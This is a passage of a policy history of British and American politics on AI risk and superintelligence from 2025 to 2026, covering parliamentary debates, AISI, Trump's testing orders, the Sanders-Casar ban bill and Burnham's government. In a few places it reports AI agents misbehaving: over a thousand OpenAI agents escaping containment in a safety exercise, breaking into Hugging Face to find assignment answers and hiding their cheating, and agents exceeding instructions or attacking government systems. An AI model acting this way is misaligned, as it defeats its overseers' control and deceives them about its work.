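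Some members had doubts. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, compared regulating AI to regulating the wheel instead of the car, and argued that AI mostly makes old harms quicker and easier to commit. This is a good argument about fraud, but it doesn't address a system that acts against its makers' wishes. Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, described a chatbot version of himself that a local company had built. Tightening its limits had made it safer but less useful, and he asked the government to give businesses room to experiment.

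Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, accused Labour of damaging public confidence and investment by repeatedly delaying its promised rules. But he did not ask for the rules himself. He warned against copying the EU and called the idea that hostile states would observe international protocols on AI "naive at best and dangerous at worst".

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that regulators should deal with most AI where people use it, and that laws on data, equality and competition already applied there. He would not predict whether a bill would come.

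### The Lords in January 2026

Peers discussed superintelligence three times in January 2026. On 8 January Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that autonomous AI might one day evade human control. He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban, and he thanked ControlAI for its help (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Several peers in the debate quoted the same industry leaders and the same 2023 statement about extinction, and Baroness Cass cut part of her speech because others had already used her quotations. Their concern may well have been sincere, but the speeches are not independent judgements.

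The Green peer Baroness Bennett was sceptical, although her party's MPs had signed the statement. She thought there was a lot of hype about human-level AI, and was more worried about depending on computers that stop working when the power fails. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on human embryology in the 1980s. That commission settled on a 14-day limit for research on embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only about two days.

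On 26 January Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, asked what plans the government had to regulate superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked how ministers could claim to take the subject seriously when they had not even published a consultation. Browne suggested a lack of regulation could hold innovation back. Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, replied that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether anyone could achieve it. She promised the government would "remain vigilant".

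Three days later Hunt, also with ControlAI's support, asked for an international moratorium on developing superintelligence. The transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026) shows that opinion did not divide neatly by party:

- Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, called a moratorium and binding international rules "our only hope". The Bishop of Hereford and Baroness Foster, a former leader of Northern Ireland's Democratic Unionists, also wanted one.
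- Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought it highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because Donald Trump would probably obstruct it.
- Lord Tarassenko, an engineer with no party, thought it unenforceable, and Lord Patel, a doctor who also sits without a party, said that moratoriums do not work.
- Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, hoped that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence at all.

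Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, made the fullest case against stopping. He accepted that serious people put the risk at around 10 per cent, but argued that superintelligence would be easier to build in secret than nuclear weapons, which North Korea had acquired anyway. If the West stopped, he argued, North Korea or al-Qaeda might build it first.

This is a strong objection to a one-sided moratorium, but Hunt had asked for an international one. Markham's claim about secrecy is also open to doubt because, as Goldsmith had pointed out in the earlier debate, the most advanced systems need scarce chips and huge data centres, which governments could monitor. Markham's argument becomes stronger if better methods let people build such systems with much less computing power.

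Lloyd told peers that Britain would be safest if it became a leader in developing and using AI. Hersey (2026) reported this as the government's way of dismissing the call for a moratorium, in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*. A strong industry could give Britain more influence over how others build AI, but Lloyd did not explain how it would stop an American or Chinese company from losing control of a system.

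### Everyone praises the institute

AISI came up in nearly all these debates, and almost everyone who mentioned it praised its work. They differed on how its role should change. Tarassenko asked for a consultation on giving it a statutory footing and requiring companies to let it test their models. Baroness Kidron, a peer without a party who had signed ControlAI's statement, wanted it to have more autonomy and power. Shockat Adam, an independent MP, asked for a stronger statutory remit, though he also complained that the change of name had pushed out work on bias. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, by a Labour supporter of the campaign, went furthest, proposing that Parliament outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence and make AISI the regulator.

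Others saw the institute as a reason to leave things as they were. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, said it provided a check on new technology "without stunting innovation", although he criticised Labour for delaying its rules. Markham thought there was probably no limit to what the country should spend on the institute's kind of work. Ministers repeatedly mentioned that it had tested more than 30 models. Lloyd said close collaboration with the companies had made this possible and was "the best way to proceed". She did not say what ministers would do if a company refused to cooperate.

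AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025 and based on two years of tests, also gave both sides evidence. By 2025 models succeeded at about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from fewer than 9 per cent in 2023. They could also complete hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from under 5 per cent. Safeguards had improved too. The time testers needed to find a general way round them rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, though testers still found a way past every system's safeguards.

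The institute also reported improvements in some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control, as the House of Lords Library noted in its briefing for Fairfax's debate. Hunt twice quoted the institute's warning that, in the worst case, unintended behaviour could lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Ministers emphasised other points. In the UK Government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, officials wrote that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the tests, and that the report was neither a prediction nor a set of policy recommendations. Narayan cited the report as proof of how seriously Britain took responsible AI. Hunt and the ministers both quoted fairly, since Hunt was describing a possible future and the ministers were describing the tests so far.

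In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos, a new model from Anthropic, and found it substantially more capable at cyber-attacks than any model it had assessed before. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, passed this on to business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They added that, by the institute's estimate, frontier models' abilities were now doubling every four months instead of every eight.

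They asked companies to discuss cyber-security at board level, get a basic government-backed certificate and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre. Businesses should already have been taking these precautions against ordinary hackers. In their letter to businesses, Kendall and Jarvis did not mention loss of control or any new duty on the companies that make the models. A more obvious place to announce such a duty was the government's programme for the next session of Parliament, which was due a month later.

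### A King's Speech without an AI bill

King Charles read out that programme on 13 May 2026, and it contained no AI bill. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called the omission conspicuous after Labour's repeated promises. The government spread its AI measures across other bills. One of them, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would create "sandboxes", in which businesses can try out new products, including AI, under controlled conditions (DLA Piper, *UK*, 2026). Policy Connect, a cross-party think tank, said sandboxes were useful but no substitute for AI legislation.

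Over the winter, ministers had presented their reasons as grounds for caution, not for abandoning the promise. They repeated that existing regulators should deal with AI where people use it. On 3 February a minister told the Lords that the government would legislate where necessary but "without stifling innovation", and wanted to keep the country competitive (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Leong, who answered Fairfax's debate for the government, said he personally thought it would be very difficult to cover everything in a single bill, "because we may miss something".

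These are sensible arguments against a general AI law, but Labour's manifesto had promised something much narrower, which concerned a handful of developers and not the many organisations that use their products. Clement-Jones interrupted Leong to ask whether regulating use gave those developers "a free pass". Leong replied that AI has several layers, from data centres to finished products, and that the government was still working out which to regulate. In the later debate, Clement-Jones argued that regulating use would fail altogether with superintelligence, because people would already have lost control of the system they were trying to regulate.

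It is unclear whether ministers ever decided to drop the bill. In December 2025 Kendall told the Commons science committee that she would legislate where needed, but did not commit to an AI bill. Spencer took her to mean there would be no generally applicable AI law before the next election, which could still have left room for a narrow one on frontier models. The Labour supporter writing for LabourList blamed "competing priorities", and City AM reported that ControlAI had urged Starmer to resist American pressure against strict rules. Both explanations are plausible, but ministers confirmed neither. By July 2026, when Burnham broke up the science department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the manifesto promise was two years old and the government had still not introduced the bill.

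## August 2025 to December 2026: divisions within both American parties

The fight in July 2025 over a moratorium on state AI laws had set Republicans in Congress against Republican governors, though mostly over protecting children and musicians' voices. Over the following year, some on the American right asked for compulsory government testing of AI and even a ban on superintelligence, while Donald Trump's technology advisers mocked the fears behind these proposals. Democrats also divided, especially after Bernie Sanders proposed his own ban.

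David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the president's chief adviser on AI, or AI "czar". In August 2025 he wrote on X that the "doomers" had been wrong. They had expected one model to start improving itself and leave all its rivals behind, he argued, but several companies now had models of similar ability. This is fair evidence against that forecast but little evidence against loss of control, since several companies with equally capable models could each lose control of one. In October Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. Ted Cruz had made a similar accusation against AI companies in general.

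### Hawley's bill and the superintelligence statement

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wanted nearly the opposite of what Sacks wanted. On 29 September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill to set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The programme would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the general threshold in Joe Biden's cancelled order. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over a model's code, training data and weights. Anyone who released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

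Developers would have to take part in the programme but would not have to pass, and the bill would give the department no power to stop a model's release, even if it found the model alarming. But within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. The programme would also help Congress judge whether AI could "pose existential threats to humanity", and draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation, which was more drastic than anything Biden had proposed.

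The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario very broadly. Its seven versions include a system that subverts attempts to shut it down and one that behaves contrary to its instructions, which would include a chatbot that answers in English when asked for French. Testers would have to separate the trivial cases from the serious ones themselves.

The sponsors described the risks in less alarming terms than their bill did. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Sen. Josh Hawley's office, includes statements from Hawley on national security, civil liberties and protections for workers, and from Blumenthal on infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. Neither statement mentions extinction or loss of control. The senators may have cared more about jobs, or thought voters did.

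Few colleagues joined them. Legisletter's page tracking the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists cosponsors from only two states, Connecticut and Tennessee. Both of Tennessee's senators are Republicans, so at least one other Republican joined Hawley. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired, and was still there in June 2026.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist;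 the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and two evangelical leaders. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) illustrated the range with Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Bannon. The institute asked in its newsletter who would have predicted Bannon and Rice signing the same letter.

This text was more demanding than the one-sentence statement of May 2023. It is good evidence that a ban appealed to prominent people on both the left and the right, but weaker evidence about the parties, because neither Bannon nor Rice held office and the signatories did not all have the same thing in mind. Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The reasons given for the statement ranged from the loss of jobs and liberties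 to extinction, so someone could sign it without believing that AI might kill everyone.

### The December order and the states

In December 2025 Trump tried to block state AI laws by executive order, after the Senate had refused to do so by legislation. A president can't repeal a state's laws, but can have federal lawyers challenge them in court. According to *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, by the American law firm Jenner & Block, the Department of Commerce had until 11 March 2026 to list the state AI laws it considered "onerous". The firm expected the most comprehensive laws, in Colorado and California, to be the main targets, but could not tell how many others the list would include.

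Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, objected that an executive order could not override state legislation. In March 2026, according to Hardin's page, he directed Florida's agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute, which wanted superintelligence banned. Their joint project, however, was a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions, the chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. DeSantis was defending his state's powers and the safety of its families, which doesn't require any view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

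### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, the model whose hacking abilities had also alarmed the British institute, and the White House began to reconsider its hands-off approach. The first plan was a modest one, under which several more companies agreed in May to let CAISI, the renamed American institute, test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had since 2024. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, thought this was enough. It supported the idea that companies could show CAISI any model with substantially new abilities a few weeks before release, without a new law. It also warned that any regulatory "choke point" would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it.

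Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but refused a few hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks, who had by then left his post, raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR. He signed a weaker version in private on 2 June. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a commentator who found the new text almost identical to the leaked draft, except that the review period was cut from 90 days to 30. The commentator called it a win for the "safety contingent" in the administration and a loss for Sacks's side. This is an outsider's reading of a private argument, but it fits the order of events.

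Under the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials design secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber-attacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The government wanted to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities with such tools. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

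BGR called the arrangement a workable starting point. Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans" because it was voluntary, as King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* reports. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, also thought Trump should have made participation compulsory, though she considered the design sound.

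### Anthropic withdraws two models

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, probably because it had no quick way to check every customer's nationality, and they returned on 1 July.

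Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary". Officials had apparently acted on a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. They had used no formal test or agreed threshold. Transformer also found it hard to tell whether they were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The Department of Defense had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to label it a "supply chain risk". Both motives could have been at work, and a real jailbreak of a model that skilled at hacking would have worried even an administration with no grudge.

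OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model that day only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to officials. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, reports that OpenAI did not want such government vetting to become the "long-term default". Sam Altman called the news "bad". The administration allowed a broad launch on 8 July.

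### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, makes the fullest case that the government's measures amount to licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single measure does, but argues that together they let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Anthropic's models had become unavailable two weeks before the government made its request to OpenAI, so OpenAI could infer what might happen if it refused. Conner (2026) repeated the charge in October in *The Many Open Questions*, which appeared in the legal publication Lawfare.

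People on the right agreed with him. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the site of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its author had said so when Trump signed the order and considered the events of June proof. Some in the industry now wished for Biden-style regulation, according to Politico reporting summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

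The denial in the order applies only to that part of the order, so it does not cover the Department of Commerce's use of export-control law against Anthropic. The denial can therefore be accurate and still give a misleading picture of Trump's policy. A writer for Just Security, an online law journal, argued that Trump could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing anyway without authority from Congress, and that the courts would soon have blocked the attempt. If so, officials had good reason to ask companies to cooperate voluntarily instead of giving them orders.

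"Licensing" describes fairly accurately what happened to two companies in June and July, but it fits the whole system less well, since a company applying for a licence can normally read the rules and appeal against a refusal. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* had described case-by-case interventions without clear rules, and the rules that followed were secret. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, and Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued to obtain it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October it was still unpublished, and Conner could not say which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Such sharing mattered to Britain, whose institute had temporarily lost access to new American models the month before.

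One detail of the framework did become public: according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it leaves out open models. A lobbyist told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3, since it depends on developers who are willing to cooperate. But American open models can also be dangerous, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

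### CAISI's part, and the reasons officials gave

Trump's June order does not name CAISI. It has officials consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST, which houses CAISI, while the NSA director decides on each model. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the group that wrote the framework as led by the NSA. CAISI, the civilian institute that Biden's officials had built to study AI's dangers, was now at most an adviser on the government's most important decisions about them. It still had voluntary agreements with the companies, and more of them than before, but *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, notes that the original agreements did not provide for telling the public what the tests found.

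Officials justified the order entirely by national security, and mostly by cyber-security. The order mentions neither existential risk nor loss of control. It covers models based only on their hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at deceiving its supervisors but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Three days later Trump signed a memorandum saying that AI used by the national security agencies must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". That is the closest his administration came to addressing either risk in these documents, and it applies to the agencies' systems, not to the ones that companies build.

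The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from safety to security. The order is still of some use to someone who fears extinction, because an AI system trying to escape human control would probably need to break into computers, and the NSA would measure how well it could do that. But Trump had gone further than Biden in restricting actual models without accepting the argument about extinction risk, which would be the most obvious reason to do so.

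### Sanders, Casar and the ban

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, had been hostile to the AI industry for reasons that had little to do with extinction. In June 2026 he proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a public investment fund. He had already begun to combine such concerns with fear of future AI that March, when he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law on AI's dangers. *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the bill cites the October statement on superintelligence and mentions "existential risks" alongside the protection of workers.

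On 3 September Sen. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, says the bill aims to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Sanders cited a recent incident of a kind that politicians in 2023 did not have as an example. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

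*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new cabinet department has written safety rules. The department would monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", or dissolution by the state. The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence worldwide.

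The sponsors define superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, a much lower bar than outperforming people at virtually all of them. The bill's full text also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, as Del Schlangen points out in *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The first trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can already automate such research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw products that leading companies are using now.

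Schlangen also objects that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and that it bans systems for what they might do rather than for harm they have done. The objection about penalties is serious if the offence is vague. The last objection is less convincing. Governments restrict nuclear material before anyone has built a bomb with it, and someone who believes superintelligence could end humanity will not want to wait for harm before restricting it.

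Some people who wanted strict regulation also thought the bill went too far. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, supports an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he objected to a ban that was permanent and that America would impose on itself alone. The sponsors' promise to seek treaties only partly answers his objection, because the American ban would not depend on them. Several employees of AI companies, however, endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who thought an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

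Other Democrats preferred lighter rules. Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed California's 2024 bill, signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Conner's think tank wanted Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with court review. Both approaches would let companies keep building frontier models under supervision, whereas Sanders and Casar wanted advanced development to stop until a new department had written its rules. Hawley, a Republican, had already joined Blumenthal in backing compulsory testing. Sanders appeared with Bannon at a conference on AI in September and, like Bannon, opposed data centres.

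Neither of the ban's two sponsors is a Republican, and the Associated Press judged it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

### Money and the midterm elections

Campaign donors also organised across party lines. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It opposed strict state regulation and began with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group led by two former congressmen, one Democratic and one Republican, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. The Future of Life Institute announced a multimillion-dollar advertising and lobbying campaign the same month. Judging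 by these opening sums, which are not totals for the election, the industry's side seems to have started with considerably more money.

Both networks were set up to support Democrats and Republicans, so the number of seats each party won in November 2026 can't show which AI policy voters preferred. Congressional elections also depend on many things besides AI. Politicians' behaviour is more informative. The Associated Press reported in September that possible presidential candidates for 2028, including Newsom and Maryland's Democratic governor, Wes Moore, were rushing out proposals on AI. They evidently expected voters to ask about it.

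After the elections, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, narrower than his own bill, should be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republicans. There is some basis for this hope, since Hawley's bill would have the Department of Energy report on models' ability to automate AI development. But Hawley was asking only for a report, and he had found very few Republicans willing to support it.

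## July to December 2026: the Burnham government and the risk of losing control

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and inherited Labour's unkept promise to put legal duties on the developers of frontier AI. On 30 November he told MPs that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and said he would make this the main focus of Britain's coming year as G20 chair. The list of measures his office published that day did not include the promised law.

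### New jobs at the centre of government

Burnham kept Kanishka Narayan as AI minister and gave him a seat in the Cabinet. In an October speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said Burnham had done this because Britain took both the potential and the risks of AI seriously. SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity* highlighted the AI post among the changes Burnham made on taking office.

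The reorganisation of 22 July broke up the science department and moved responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, for reasons unrelated to the dangers of AI. The Cabinet Office said Burnham wanted a stronger centre of government, more power for local leaders and growth across the whole country. The government also seems to have been in no hurry to finish the move. When AISI posted its letter to Burnham at the end of November, its website still listed it as part of the old science department.

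A smaller appointment is probably better evidence of how Burnham wanted to use the institute. On 23 September the government made Jade Leung, previously AISI's chief technology officer, vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The taskforce exists to pursue growth. Leung's second job meant that someone who had spent years testing dangerous models would advise it, but it also tied the institute's leadership more closely to a body with different priorities.

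### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The peers who debated superintelligence in January had relied mostly on quotations from worried industry leaders, but by the autumn they could point to actual incidents. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, an article for openDemocracy, describes increasing reports of AI agents from American laboratories behaving unpredictably and launching cyber-attacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. In another incident that summer, an agent went beyond its instructions at AISI itself.

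The incident at AISI is less damning than it sounds, because the institute tests how agents behave and so is more likely than most places to see one misbehave. None of these incidents shows that an AI system could escape control permanently, but they weaken the argument, common among sceptics in 2023, that software does only what people tell it to.

Breese also credits the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, with bringing superintelligence to wide public attention. Coxon accused the AI companies of failing to "act responsibly" and believed that "AI could kill us all by the end of the decade". Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but it doesn't make the forecast more likely to be right.

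Pressure from MPs began on 4 September, when Chi Onwurah, who had chaired the Commons science committee when Labour renamed the institute, raised her concerns in a letter. Three days later Narayan made a written statement to Parliament. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked about a model that AISI had reportedly not received. Access to models was the weakest point in the institute's arrangements, and AISI temporarily lost access to new American models that same month.

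### A bill to ban superintelligence

In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed letting ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September he went further and introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel told *The Guardian* that he wanted a clear framework under which nobody could create such AI.

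He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Such bills rarely get further unless the government makes time for them. The second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on Friday 13 November. Most backbench bills lower down the list on a Friday run out of time or are blocked by a single MP's objection.

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support of the bill. The signatories included 15 former ministers, among them the Conservative Zac Goldsmith, as well as John McDonnell from the Labour left, the former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster, the broadcaster Floella Benjamin and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. ControlAI published the letter. Its earlier campaign had asked only for binding regulation, and 88 MPs and peers had signed that campaign's statement by May. Nearly as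 many were willing to ask for an outright ban four months later, which suggests that many of the original supporters wanted more than the statement had asked for. The signatories were still a small minority of Parliament and could not decide government policy.

The signatories also asked Burnham to use the G20 to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement. This does not address the main difficulty, which is that American and Chinese companies build most frontier models. A coalition without their governments would mostly bind countries that were not about to build superintelligence. Several of those countries supply equipment that chipmakers need, which could give the coalition some influence, but its members would have to be willing to use it against Washington.

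The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, but Burnham did take up the diplomatic half of the request. At the United Nations later that month, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could produce one worldwide set of standards for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He argued that Britain was well placed for this as America's closest ally, with deep ties to the EU and working relations with China, India and Brazil. His offer depended on other countries wanting an agreement, and only hours earlier Donald Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence".

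### Had Britain already banned it?

At Labour's conference Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and to follow this with a "new global code". Narayan took a different tone with people who wanted a domestic law, complaining of "doomerism" in Westminster. At a Politico event he claimed that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, so he saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

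Breese sets out Narayan's two reasons. The first was that Britain does not have the electricity or data centres to build superintelligence. That shortage reflects the state of the country's industry rather than a ban, and Labour had been trying to end it since January 2025, when Matt Clifford's plan called for far more computing power. If the plan worked, Narayan's first safeguard would disappear.

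His second reason was copyright, which he said made it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier large language model in Britain, because developers train such models on huge amounts of other people's writing. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train on its own material or on material it has licensed, so Narayan was describing how expensive and difficult it is to get enough licences. A company that trained on unlicensed work could be sued by the copyright owners but would probably not be committing a crime.

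Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing pointed to the closest thing to a test in the British courts, Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI. The picture agency sued over, among other things, the copying of its photographs to train an image generator, but dropped that claim after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain. Copyright law may therefore encourage developers to train elsewhere, which would not address the British public's worries about losing control of the finished system. Sobel's bill at least covered the deployment and operation of superintelligence, wherever it was built.

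Narayan's argument also has an odd consequence. If copyright law were the country's protection against superintelligence, a company could remove that protection by paying authors enough.

### The measures of 12 October

About two weeks after the conference, Narayan sounded more concerned. In his speech at Imperial College, he said people were crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and that the machines they built must leave humans in charge. He may have been using "super intelligence" as loosely as the American government now does. He called the recent predictions from AI companies and their employees extraordinary, and said the public was right to expect ministers to take such warnings extremely seriously.

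Yet when Narayan described what taking them seriously involved, he began with "new social harms". He was proud of having banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and of announcing a social media ban for children under 16. Both measures address present harms. Campaigners had accused Sunak in 2023 of responding to such harms with talk of extinction, and Narayan came close to doing the opposite.

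The main new measure on frontier AI itself was a document, published that afternoon, in which AISI gave a first view of where technical standards most needed to improve. Narayan wanted the institute to play a large part in shaping such standards internationally. He argued that no country could protect itself alone, because developers were releasing increasingly capable models openly. This was sensible but hard to reconcile with his claim that British copyright law had already dealt with superintelligence. He promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but did not say what would make it necessary.

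He opened by saying that Parliament's laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little until 1833, when the state created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. He concluded that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as laws, and cited AISI, with over a hundred technical experts, as one such institution.

The history supports him only in part. The early factory laws failed because nobody could enforce them, and the Act of 1833 fixed this by giving inspectors the right to enter mills and punish owners who broke the rules. AISI has expertise but no such authority, and it can examine a company's models only if the company agrees.

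### The letter of 29 November

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, sent Burnham, the Labour prime minister, a four-page warning letter on Sunday 29 November. De Zoete had advised Sunak's Conservative government on AI in 2023.

The directors start from companies' current use of AI to build their next models, and from evidence that this speeds up the work. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives two of the directors' figures. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and they measure different things. OpenAI's figure shows how much computing it devoted to its agents, which could be a poor guide to what the agents achieved, though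 a company doesn't usually spend that much on something it finds useless.

The directors call it "highly uncertain" how far this will go, but their claims about safety are firmer. According to Faisal, they wrote that nobody knows how to make sure a model always does what its developers want. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, adds their view that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence those techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This doesn't prove that the techniques will fail, but regulators expect makers of aircraft and medicines to supply evidence that their products work before the public is exposed to them. On the directors' account, no developer of frontier AI could supply such evidence.

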